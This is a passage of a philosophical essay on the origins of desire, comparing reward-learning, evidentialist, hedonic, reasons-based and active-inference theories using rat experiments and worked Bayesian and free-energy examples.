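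De Font-Reaulx also doubts that one theory can cover both a taste for calories and the wish to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Food produces its signal within seconds. A mathematician might work on the proof for years without being able to tell how close she was, so a reward based on distance to the goal would teach her little. Having a goal may still help her keep going. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that people's attachment to goals they have chosen helps keep them motivated when there is no immediate, tangible reward, saves mental effort and protects the goal from distractions. In one experiment that Molinaro and Collins cite, participants headed for one of two equally distant targets until an apparently random disruption moved them closer to the other. Most kept going towards the original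 target, although switching would have been quicker.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution, evidentialism, starts from a comparison with sight. Light from a tree produces a signal in the eye, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is of the distance, not the signal. In the same way, a sweet taste produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate how valuable the food is. De Font-Reaulx calls this value "basic value" and holds that the mind tries to obtain as much of it as possible. In the programme of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, de Font-Reaulx describes the evidence as pre-reflective, meaning that it can affect what people want without their thinking about it.

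The standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem is a Markov decision process, in which the reward r both trains the agent and defines what it is trying to maximise. De Font-Reaulx's formal version changes this model by introducing a hidden parameter θ (theta), which determines the basic value u of each step. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, but does not observe u.

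An ideal agent would start with some degree of belief in each possible θ and revise it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the agent rescales the results so that its beliefs add up to 1. It then values each option by averaging over the possibilities. For example, suppose the agent thinks a soup is equally likely to have a basic value of 1 or 0, so its estimate is 0.5. The soup has an 80% chance of tasting pleasant if it is worth 1 and a 20% chance if it is worth 0. After one pleasant taste, the agent's belief that the soup is worth 1 rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, and so does its estimate.

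Brains may not do anything so elaborate, so it matters that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also work. The agent uses o where the standard rule has r:

error = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

De Font-Reaulx proves that the learned values converge on the correct ones if the signal is right on average for each kind of step, so that the expected value of o equals u. For example, a meal worth 1 could give a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the errors would cancel out over many meals. The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for every state.

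If the signal is systematically wrong, its errors do not cancel out. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but sweetness produces the signal. Suppose a doughnut is worth −1 and gives a signal of 1 every time. If the agent registers no further consequences, the doughnut's learned value rises towards 1, as the tone's did when food followed it, and more experience makes the estimate worse.

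People can sometimes correct such mistakes by other means. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading on the label that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite. De Font-Reaulx takes this to show that reasoning can change estimates of value directly. The temporal-difference rule does not use the information on the label, so evidentialism needs a second way of updating values.

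Singh and colleagues' first simulation gives some reason to doubt that evolution would make the reward signal right on average. The best reward function penalised thirst, although thirst did not itself lower fitness. If basic value were fitness, the signal would be biased, and the agents did better because of that bias. An evidentialist can reply that basic value is not fitness, but then has to say what it is.

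### Why not manufacture the evidence?

An agent that wanted reward signals would have a reason to produce them artificially, but an agent that wanted basic value would only be giving itself misleading evidence by doing so. De Font-Reaulx compares the artificial signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. In the soup example, suppose the agent learns that the cook has added a chemical that makes any soup taste pleasant. The pleasant taste is then equally likely whether the soup is worth 1 or 0, so the agent's estimate stays at 0.5.

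This improves on Byrnes's explanation, which works best for people who have never tried electrical stimulation. An evidentialist can say that even someone who has tried it and loved it still has a reason to refuse it, because the pleasure was not evidence of the stimulation's value.

But this answer applies only to an agent that knows where its signals come from and can use that knowledge. A simple temporal-difference learner would treat a signal from an electrode like any other and raise the value of pressing the button. The bar-pressing rats behaved this way. Optical illusions tend to persist even after people know about them, and the same may be true of the effects of drugs. Someone can know that a drug is hijacking their reward system and still crave it. Evidentialism explains why a rational agent would refuse to wirehead, as de Font-Reaulx claims, but it doesn't show that a person would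 manage to refuse.

### What is basic value?

De Font-Reaulx denies that evidentialism requires a mysterious property of goodness for the brain to detect. Basic value is whatever quantity has the role in the mind of producing motivation in proportion to its amount. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by what he takes to be holy, even if nothing in the world is holy. Whether anything makes his estimates accurate is a separate question.

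The example shows that a mind can pursue something that does not exist, but it helps less in deciding whether a signal is misleading. We can check a judgment of distance by walking to the tree. It is harder to check an agent that eats sweets because sweetness produces its reward signal. The agent may be trying to be healthy with a biased signal, or trying to taste sweet things and doing very well. If it never corrects itself, both descriptions fit everything it does. Its estimate of value motivates it equally in either case, so the estimate's role in motivation can't show which description is right.

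The natural way to choose is to look at how the agent would revise its wants if it knew more. If learning about calories makes it want doughnuts less, that suggests it wanted to be healthy. This is not decisive, because an agent with an innate dislike of illness and a good model of the world would respond to the information in the same way. And if basic value is whatever the agent would want after all such revisions, it is a fact about the agent's mind. That makes it less mysterious, but also less like the distance to a tree, which does not depend on the agent's mind.

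De Font-Reaulx also concludes that nothing has purely terminal or purely instrumental value, because every motivation aims at basic value. This could make the father's love for his daughter look like a means again, but the comparison with perception offers a way to avoid that. Just as someone can see that a tree is far away without seeing the tree as a means to distance, a father can learn from reward how much his daughter matters without seeing her as a source of something else.

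### Learning about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI researchers, place the hidden quantity inside the person. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they distinguish learning, in which an animal's behaviour adapts to its surroundings, from learning about something, which requires the animal to represent the thing and update that representation on evidence. They think people learn about their own values in this stronger sense, because people talk as if they can be wrong about what they value, for example by saying "I thought I wanted X" or describing an earlier goal as a social script.

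Facts about the world don't seem to determine what anyone should value, so it is unclear where evidence about values could come from. Wentworth and Lorell answer that it comes from reward. In their example, someone eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae, and the eater's disgust lowers the estimate of their value. Hearing that they are very healthy raises the estimate again without any reward signal, because the eater already values health. Finally, the eater reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whatever the eater's values were, so it is weak evidence about those values, and the estimate partly recovers.

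Statisticians call the last step explaining away: finding one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely. It also makes the theory testable, since beliefs about values should show the same effects as other beliefs. Everyday experience gives the theory mixed support. People often go off a food after being sick, even when they know that a virus was to blame. If reward worked only as evidence, knowing about the virus should restore their appetite for the food. Wentworth and Lorell allow that the eater may still feel some disgust and have to override it. But then the feeling and the belief about value are separate states, and someone who avoids the food while believing it is good has a desire that the belief does not explain.

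The way people talk is also weak evidence that they discover values they already had. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a doctor" may have been mistaken about a lasting value, or may have had a desire that has since gone. The theory needs values to stay fixed long enough for evidence about them to accumulate. If reward also changes values, as Byrnes believes, the eater's first taste of escamoles may have created the liking it seemed to reveal.

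### Railton on disappointed desires

The philosopher Peter Railton argues that experience can change a desire directly, without a separate belief about one's values. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), he describes a law graduate who achieves her dream of becoming a partner in a leading New York firm, then finds that she doesn't want the life after all. He thinks a desire combines a favourable feeling towards something with an expectation that it will be satisfying or beneficial, and this expectation motivates the person to pursue it. The feeling tends to strengthen when experience exceeds the expectation and weaken when it falls short. The lawyer's repeated disappointment weakens her desire, much as a negative prediction error lowers a learned value.

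Defenders of the usual view say that only her beliefs have changed. They say she always wanted a satisfying life and wrongly thought that a partnership would provide one. Railton replies with an observation from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that people can be fully convinced that a distant benefit is greater than a near one and still prefer the near one. Their belief is correct but their desire is out of proportion to the benefits, so learning what to want must involve more than correcting beliefs.

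This also gives Railton an answer to the problem of "besires" that Pober's theory faced. A desire can both adjust to the world and move us to change it because it combines a favourable feeling, which can be out of proportion to what the thing is worth, with a motivation to bring the thing about. Railton argues that these parts are distinct because people with addictions can crave a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. Normally the feeling guides the motivation, and a sufficiently favourable impression of something new can create a new intrinsic desire. Advertisers exploit this when they show a watch on the wrist of someone confident and attractive.

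A blog post on an earlier paper of Railton's, *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), objects that a desire which depends on an expectation looks instrumental. If someone wants an exotic fruit because they expect a new and pleasant taste, they really want the taste. The post suggests that Railton could reply that a person can want something for its own sake even if the desire causally depends on the expectation. Ben's case supports this reading. If Columbus wins a dull game and Ben feels flat afterwards, he has still got what he wanted. A season of flat victories might cause him to lose the desire, but a good feeling would still not have been part of what he desired.

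It is less clear whether such changes amount to learning. The post also describes someone who gets a headache whenever they eat ice cream, and who still dislikes ice cream after finding out how to avoid the headaches. Another blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018), accepts Railton's description of the mechanism but doubts that it teaches people the true value of things. It gives the example of a bee sting, which can leave someone wanting to be away from bees for its own sake, and not just to avoid being stung. In both cases experience has produced a new intrinsic aversion, but it would be odd to say the person has discovered that ice cream or bees are bad in themselves. Railton counts a change as learning only if it responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value, so he needs an account of genuine value as much as de Font-Reaulx needs one of basic value.

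In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) accepts that every learner needs some unlearned structure, such as default dispositions and starting assumptions, but doubts that people need much specific innate knowledge. His account of desire requires at least that newborns find some experiences satisfying and others not, because otherwise nothing could exceed or disappoint their expectations.

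## The views that desires come from pleasure or from reasons

Railton's account requires newborns to find some experiences satisfying. Other philosophers go further and hold that pleasure, rather than reward learning as such, makes people want things. Experiments on rats suggest that pleasure and reward can occur separately, although they usually occur together, as when a baby tastes sugar. Another group of philosophers thinks that desires respond to judgement, and that people can come to want something by concluding that they have reason to.

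### Pleasure as a goal and pleasure as a cause

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates the traditional hedonist's claim about what people want from a claim about what makes desires last. Suppose Ana wants her friend Tom to recover from an illness. According to the traditional hedonist, she wants this because she believes his recovery would please her. According to Garson's "reinforcement hedonism", she can want it purely for Tom's sake, but she would soon stop wanting it if the desire had no connection with pleasure.

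The pleasure need not come from getting what one wants. Garson describes a monk who has a lifelong desire for sex and never satisfies it. The monk enjoys imagining sex, and this pleasure keeps the desire going. Similarly, someone may enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that taking it would be unpleasant. But these people may enjoy the thought because they have the desire, and if so, the pleasure does not explain why the desire persists. A monk who wanted sex for forty years but felt only shame at the thought of it would be strong evidence against Garson's view.

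Garson rejects traditional hedonism partly because of an evolutionary argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Parents who want only their own pleasure will look after a child only while they believe that doing so is pleasant. Parents who want the child to do well for its own sake don't need that belief, so natural selection should favour them. Stephen Stich replied that the belief could be so deeply entrenched that no evidence would dislodge it. Garson answers that the hedonistic parent's care still depends on an extra part that can fail, for example if a mutation prevents the belief from forming. This explains why natural selection might favour direct concern for children, but doesn't show that it did.

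Garson supports reinforcement hedonism with evidence from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water and the experimenter made it nauseous a few hours later. The rat still pursued sugar water until it tasted the drink again and immediately felt sick. It then quickly lost the goal. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and displeasure adjust the value an animal places on its goals, which keeps those goals in line with its body's needs.

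Garson accepts that a traditional hedonist could explain this result too, and has no argument that pleasure is the only thing that reinforces desires. Garson also says the theory would be undermined if one event in the brain caused both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, because the pleasure would then be a side effect. Schroeder thinks that dopamine release is such an event.

### Desires with pleasure built in

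Morillo's theory avoids this problem by identifying the pleasure with the dopamine release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain them, and so she identifies them with the event in the brain that starts an action.

She counted this event as pleasure because activity in the reward system coincides with pleasure and stimulating the system seems to cause it. But some drugs cause pleasure without acting through this system. The stimulation evidence is also weaker than it looked. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, describes people who could press a button to stimulate areas near the striatum. They pressed it almost continually, but showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly felt an urge to press it again.

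In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers also thinks pleasure is essential to desire, but he does not identify pleasure with dopamine. On his view, to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes pleasure. Suppose Ben is deciding whether to go to a game on a freezing night. When he imagines the game and the walk home, evaluative networks in his brain respond with some pleasure to the game and some displeasure to the walk, much as they would to the events themselves. These responses become part of how he represents each event, so the game seems good to him and the walk seems bad.

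Pleasure and displeasure therefore serve as a common currency that lets someone compare honey with bee stings. Carruthers (2024), in *Human Motives*, argues that this does not mean people do everything for the sake of pleasure, because pleasure is a representation of value. When someone saves a stranger's life, the pleasure they anticipate consists in the rescue seeming worthwhile in itself, so they are not saving the stranger in order to feel good.

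According to Carruthers, pleasure represents adaptive value, which is a thing's contribution to the survival and reproduction of the person and their relatives, though people need not think of it in those terms. Pleasure represents adaptive value because it carries information about it, and this information explains why pleasure came to guide choice and learning. A desire can then be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. De Font-Reaulx left open what basic value is, and adaptive value would be one answer.

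If pleasure represents adaptive value, Ben's delight at a Columbus win is probably a mistake, since the result is unlikely to affect how many descendants he has. Yet if a biologist told him this, Ben would not think he had been wrong to want the win. Adaptive value is a good explanation of why people feel pleasure at all, but a poor standard for judging what they want.

#### How much this leaves to reward learning

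In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) concedes a great deal to reward learning. He accepts that learned pleasures develop from primary reinforcers, which in people include signs of liking or admiration from others in the community, and that prediction errors adjust those pleasures. In this account, pleasure plays the role of r in the temporal-difference rule.

Carruthers and Schroeder could therefore agree about much of how a desire develops and still disagree about which part of the process is the desire. Their disagreement affects what can be innate. A newborn's pleasure in sugar may be innate, but on Carruthers's theory the newborn cannot desire sugar until it can represent sugar that it isn't yet tasting. Likewise, the dehydrated young rats might have enjoyed water without desiring it.

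Beliefs also affect pleasure without any new reward. Wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good. Jumping out of an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the person believes they are wearing a working parachute. So reasoning can influence desire by changing beliefs, even if every desire has to contain pleasure.

#### Pleasure in what one imagines

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defines a desire as a feeling of pleasure in what one imagines, or a disposition to have that feeling. This explains how people usually know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel, whereas other people have to ask you or watch what you do.

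Smithies's theory also clearly implies that the version of Radioman whose brain produces a learning signal whenever a radio comes on doesn't desire that radios be on. However well he learns to find them, he takes no pleasure in the thought of their being on. By contrast, Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and cannot act, but they enjoy the thought of sunshine. It is much easier to believe that they want sunshine than that Schroeder's motionless, unfeeling creature does.

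The theory may count too many things as desires. Someone might enjoy imagining a life alone in the woods, away from work and family, and sincerely deny wanting it. Smithies answers that this person has a weak desire that stronger ones outweigh. That is plausible for some daydreams, but others seem pleasant partly because there is no possibility of carrying them out.

### Wanting without liking

Every theory on which desire contains pleasure must account for the work of Berridge and Robinson. To measure a rat's pleasure separately from its motivation, experimenters deliver a taste straight into its mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything. They film its face and count the reactions that sweet tastes produce, such as rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking. Human infants show some of the same reactions.

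For *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a toxin to destroy most of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and no longer ate on their own, but they reacted to sugar in the mouth as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that was paired with nausea. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues for them, but not for "liking", the pleasure itself.

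Other experiments increase either wanting or pleasure without increasing the other. *Liking versus Wanting* describes how stimulating one area in the ventral striatum makes animals eat more vigorously and work harder for food without increasing their pleasure reactions. Stimulating a different area increases the reactions but not the amount eaten. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, researchers raised rats' pleasure reactions to weak sugar water by injecting any of three drugs, including an opioid, into a small region at the base of the brain.

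Some evidence suggests that dopamine does contribute to pleasure. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor make rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts, just as they do when the sugar is more dilute. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* describes this as a sign of blunted pleasure. But licking is voluntary, and *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that voluntary measures depend on motivation as well as enjoyment. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, rats usually released more dopamine when sugar reached their mouths than when bitter quinine did. The sugar response would be larger in about 81% of random pairings of a sugar trial with a quinine trial. So dopamine often tracks how pleasant a taste is, but this doesn't show that dopamine produces the pleasure.

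The depletion study is close to decisive against Morillo. If pleasure were dopamine release, rats with almost no dopamine should not enjoy sugar, but these rats still appeared to. The study is also a problem for Schroeder, because the rats acquired a new dislike without the system that he thinks drives such learning.

#### Carruthers's reply

Carruthers's theory faces a different problem. Some people who crave a drug that no longer pleases them seem not even to expect pleasure from it. *Liking versus Wanting* adds a milder case, in which Carruthers is bored with solitaire and quite happy to return to work, but plays yet another game after deciding to stop. If desires have pleasure built in, neither case should be possible.

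Carruthers replies that "wanting" in this sense is having a goal, a state more like an intention. It can't be just a habit, because someone used to injecting a drug may be satisfied with snorting it, which takes quite different movements. It also isn't like an urge to run from a bear, because getting the drug can take elaborate planning. Carruthers proposes that people acquire goals in two ways. They may imagine the options and choose the one that seems best. Or a cue, such as the sight of a syringe, may combine with a value stored from past rewards and set the goal directly.

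The evidence for the direct route comes from experiments like Dickinson's. A rat learns to pull a chain for food, then receives a drug that will make the food disgusting. It keeps working hard at the chain until it tastes the food and finds it disgusting. Carruthers argues that if the rat had chosen by imagining the food, it should have felt disgust in advance, as people do when they think of something that recently made them ill.

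In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Carruthers argues that the ordinary word "desire" covers two kinds of state, goals and feeling-based desires, and that only the second kind contains pleasure. This protects the pleasure theory but has serious drawbacks. On this view, past reward can give someone a new goal that they pursue for its own sake, with no pleasure involved, and a reward theorist will say that this is exactly what a learned desire is. It also starts to look as if "desire", like "jade", doesn't name a single natural kind.

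Carruthers may not need to concede so much. Garson reports that nobody had documented a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure at all from it. People with addictions may expect a little pleasure, or at least relief. Until someone finds a clear case, the experiments on rats show only that wanting and liking have separable causes in the brain, not that human desires occur without any anticipated pleasure.

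### Wanting what one judges worth wanting

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a belief can give rise to a desire. Someone who believes they would want to do something if fully rational, but doesn't want to do it, has attitudes that don't fit together. Rational people tend to correct such a mismatch, so the belief tends to produce the desire. Smith imagines someone who plans to vote for a libertarian party, loses an argument about justice and comes to want to vote for the social democrats.

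One objection is that the voter is applying an old desire to a new case. Perhaps the voter always wanted to do what is right, or to be rational, and has only learned what that involves. The wish to vote differently would then be a realizer desire, like the wish not to yell at the drunk outside the window. A reward theorist could add that the old desire came from years of praise for being fair and consistent. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) defends the view that action always requires desire. Sinhababu's later book lists "imperviousness to reasoning" among desire's features, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

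Smith answers that good people care directly about justice and about their friends. Someone who cared about them only because caring is right would have a kind of fetish about morality. There is also a threat of regress, because if people needed a desire to be rational before any belief could change what they want, that desire would seem to need another before it could have any effect. At some point a person must simply be disposed to adjust their desires to their beliefs.

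I think this shows that a desire to be rational need not be involved, but not that it never is. The voter could have changed either with or without that desire. To tell which, we would have to know whether the new concern for justice survived when the voter stopped caring about being right. Even a mere disposition to make one's attitudes fit together has to start from existing attitudes, so Smith can allow that reward and innate motives supplied many of them.

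#### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory holds that a desire is itself a belief, not something that follows from one. As McCormack (2023) explains in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, Gregory's theory says that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, where the belief comes with some disposition to act. No feeling is necessary. On this view, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios because he sees no reason to do so.

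Gregory's main evidence is that desires respond to evidence, as beliefs do. For example, someone who wants a coffee may stop wanting it when they remember that it would be their third before noon and infer that it would make them sick. If Gregory is right, a person can acquire a new desire by reasoning their way to a new belief about what they have reason to do, without also needing a desire to be rational. But many beliefs about reasons leave people unmoved, so Gregory counts as desires only those that come with a disposition to act. Reward learning could supply that disposition, in which case it would determine which of a person's beliefs about reasons become desires.

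Animals are also a problem for Gregory's view, because a rat wants to get away from a cat but probably has no beliefs about reasons. Gregory could deny that the rat's state is a desire of the same kind as a person's, but then experiments on rats would be much less relevant to the origins of human desire.

#### Desires as perceptions of value

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. Stampe points out that someone can consistently claim to believe that a thing is good although it doesn't seem good to them, but can't consistently claim to want it although it doesn't seem good in any way. Unlike Gregory's theory, this one easily explains why desires often survive argument. Just as two equal lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, a third coffee can still seem attractive to someone who knows it will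 make them sick.

Gregory objects that the theory now makes desires too resistant to reasoning, since people can reason themselves out of wanting coffee but not out of seeing an illusion. McCormack replies that what people perceive depends on what they know. In McCormack's example, Giulia sees two species of tree in a eucalyptus forest because the saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones. Once Valentina explains that the leaves change with age, Giulia sees the saplings as young versions of the same tree. Similarly, a vegan who learns that marshmallows contain gelatine may immediately find them repulsive.

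The vegan's new aversion to marshmallows responds to evidence, but it may not be intrinsic, because the vegan already objected to eating animal products and learned that marshmallows are one. The coffee drinker likewise already wanted not to feel sick. These examples show that reasoning can redirect existing desires, which reward theorists accept, but they leave open whether it can create a new intrinsic desire.

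McCormack's account of stubborn desires also leaves room for reward. Someone who always pictures the taste and the lift when they think of coffee may go on wanting it even if they believe a third cup will make them nauseous. McCormack treats such habits of imagination as part of the background against which things seem good or bad. Years of enjoying coffee are a likely source of these habits, and being told about the nausea gives the drinker much less practice in imagining it.

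## The view that desires are expectations about one's own future

According to active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, a desire is a kind of expectation. When Ben gets thirsty at a game, his brain predicts that he will soon be drinking, and he walks to the fountain because that makes the prediction come true. Pober also identifies desires with expectations, but means expectations of reward, whereas Ben's expectation is about the drink itself.

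Instead of a reward function, the agent has a probability distribution over the situations it expects to be in, given the kind of creature it is. In statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to a possibility before seeing the evidence. The agent's distribution is therefore literally an innate motivational prior, at least when the agent inherits it.

### Expected free energy

The theory starts from mismatches between what an agent predicts and what its senses register. The agent can remove a mismatch by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define an outcome's surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives it, whether or not the agent feels surprised. Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every hidden cause the outcome could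 have had, so the agent instead minimises free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise.

To choose a plan, the agent estimates the free energy it would face if it followed each one. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, split this estimate into two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the states the agent predicts under a plan and the states it prefers. Let Q(s) be the predicted probability of state s and C(s) its preferred probability. Then

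risk = the sum over all states of Q(s) × ln(Q(s) ÷ C(s))

Suppose an agent prefers being warm to being cold at 0.9 to 0.1. If it stays where it is, it will be warm with probability 0.2, and if it moves, with probability 0.8. The risks, in units called nats, are

staying: 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.36

moving: 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.04

So the agent moves. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew what state it was in. An agent that senses the temperature perfectly has an ambiguity of 0. If the new place made its temperature sense useless, so that it was equally likely to register warm or cold whatever the actual temperature, an ambiguity of 0.69 nats would also count against moving. The agent would still move, but it would prefer somewhere equally warm where its senses worked.

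The same total can be written in terms of the information the agent stands to gain. A plan has low expected free energy if its outcomes match the agent's preferences and reveal a lot about the hidden state of the world, so even an agent with no preferences will explore. Singh and colleagues had to count curiosity as a primary reward, whereas in active inference it follows from a formula that is partly a choice. Sajid and colleagues mention an alternative that produces agents that do not seek information, and say they keep the ambiguity term because they want to model curious agents. Curiosity is therefore as much a starting assumption in active inference as it is in a reward function that includes it.

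### Where the preferences come from

Some preferences could be inherited. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of prior beliefs that natural selection could supply, and says that experience can shape others. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* similarly suggests that preferences linked to survival are probably hardwired, while goals that depend on circumstances can change. Inherited preferences closely resemble homeostatic set points. On this view, the dehydrated young rats could have expected from birth to have enough water in their bodies.

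Sajid and colleagues simulated how an agent might learn the rest. Their agent moved around a frozen lake of nine squares. One square had a hole and another had a Frisbee, and the agent could not leave either square once it got there. It began with no preferences and kept a tally of the outcomes it met, which served as its preferences. The tally started at 1 each for positive, negative and neutral scores. If each fall into the hole adds 1 to the tally for negative scores, then after four falls the agent gives a negative score a preferred probability of 5/7 (about 0.71) and the other two 1/7 each.

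The agent came to seek out the hole in runs where it met the hole first and kept falling in, and the Frisbee in runs where it kept getting the Frisbee. When the agent was also learning what it would observe on each square, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

If an agent learns from reward and loses some with every fall, it learns to avoid the hole, however often it has fallen in. The agent in the simulation instead comes to prefer whatever happens to it most. Sajid and colleagues accept this consequence and count an agent as successful if it settles into a consistent way of behaving, even if an observer would call the behaviour a failure.

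The rule is hard to believe as an account of human wants. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, imagine an agent that follows it in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent orders at random, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, starts to favour spaghetti and ends up eating it happily for life. They object that people can tell after one bite whether they like a dish, and can get tired of a dish they eat every day. The rule could explain why Ben took to the team that was always on television at home, but it also implies that if the team usually lost, he would have come to want it to lose.

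One could reply that people inherit preferences about tastes and feelings, and that frequency only determines the details. But then the inherited preferences would do much of what primary reinforcers do in other theories. Researchers have not settled how preferences are learned. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) studied agents with different kinds of preferences in a small grid world, but left for future work how an agent could learn its preferences progressively.

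### When active inference and reward learning agree

A reward function can be turned into preferences by making rewarding states more probable. Da Costa and colleagues use the rule

C(s) ∝ exp(β × R(s))

where R(s) is the reward in state s and β (beta) determines how sharply the preferences favour the best states. When β is small, the agent can behave quite differently from one that maximises reward. Suppose the cold agent can also enter a heated room where it is certain to be warm:

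| Option | Chance of being warm | Risk if it prefers warmth at 0.9 | Risk if it prefers warmth at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 1.36 | 3.19 |
| Move | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Enter the heated room | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A reward maximiser always enters the heated room, where warmth is certain. The agent with a target probability of 0.9 for warmth moves instead, which gives it a 0.8 chance of being warm. Its target includes being cold a tenth of the time, and a 0.8 chance of warmth matches that more closely than certain warmth does. With the sharper preference, the agent enters the heated room.

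Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows the effects of its actions and works out its current state exactly. Even then, the standard method for choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. It scores a first step by combining all the plans that begin with it, including ones the agent would later have reason to drop. A newer method, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, and is optimal over any finite number of steps.

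The simulations on the frozen lake fit this result. Sajid and colleagues gave matching goals to an active inference agent and a reinforcement learner that also tracked its uncertainty. The active inference agent scored 99.52 out of 100 and the reinforcement learner 99.77, and both needed about three moves. When the Frisbee and the hole swapped places from time to time, the active inference agent scored 98.90 and the reinforcement learner 64.39. This gap came from the agents' beliefs rather than their motives. The active inference agent's model already included both arrangements, so it could infer that a swap had happened. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learner with a richer model might do as well.

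So an observer often can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is maximising reward or fulfilling sharp expectations about itself. Changes in its preferences are better evidence. If an agent starts to seek out a hole after repeatedly falling into it, it is not learning from a signal that punishes falling.

### The dark-room problem

One objection to this view is that an agent that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since it could predict everything that happened. People don't do this. The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. People also expect to be fed, so their growing hunger would conflict with their expectations until they left the room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith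 has recently repeated the objection, and a 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him in the same way, adding that models differ between individuals as well as species.

Another reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will leave the room to find things out. They were responding to Sun and Firestone (2020), who had pointed out that people also leave dark rooms for reasons other than useful exploration, such as to dance, give to charity, read poetry and ride rollercoasters.

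These replies show that the theory doesn't imply that people should stay in dark rooms. They are less successful at explaining why people leave, because an agent with a different prior would stay. Some defenders say that people leave because they are optimistic about what is outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which is sympathetic to the theory, objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding itself in the dark. To explain why someone reads poetry, the theory needs a prior that favours poetry or something poetry provides. Its defenders then have to explain where that prior came from, which is the same question as in the case of Ben and the Blue Jackets.

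### Can predictions replace desires?

In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, and that a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. For Clark, someone who wants coffee predicts what they would experience if they got some. Whether the prediction leads them to act depends on its precision, the weight the brain gives it relative to sensory evidence. A precise prediction persists despite evidence that there is no coffee yet, so the person acts until it comes true.

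The philosopher Colin Klein objects that people would have to hold on to such predictions in some situations and readily give them up in others. Junker and colleagues explain his argument with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". It can move people to drink only if they keep it through long periods of thirst without water. Otherwise they could simply conclude that they don't drink when thirsty. But they should give it up as soon as they learn that the water is contaminated. Clark could add an exception for contaminated water, but people would need a vast number of such exceptions, and it is implausible that they are born with them or have learned them all. If desires are separate from beliefs, people who learn that the water is contaminated simply stop wanting it.

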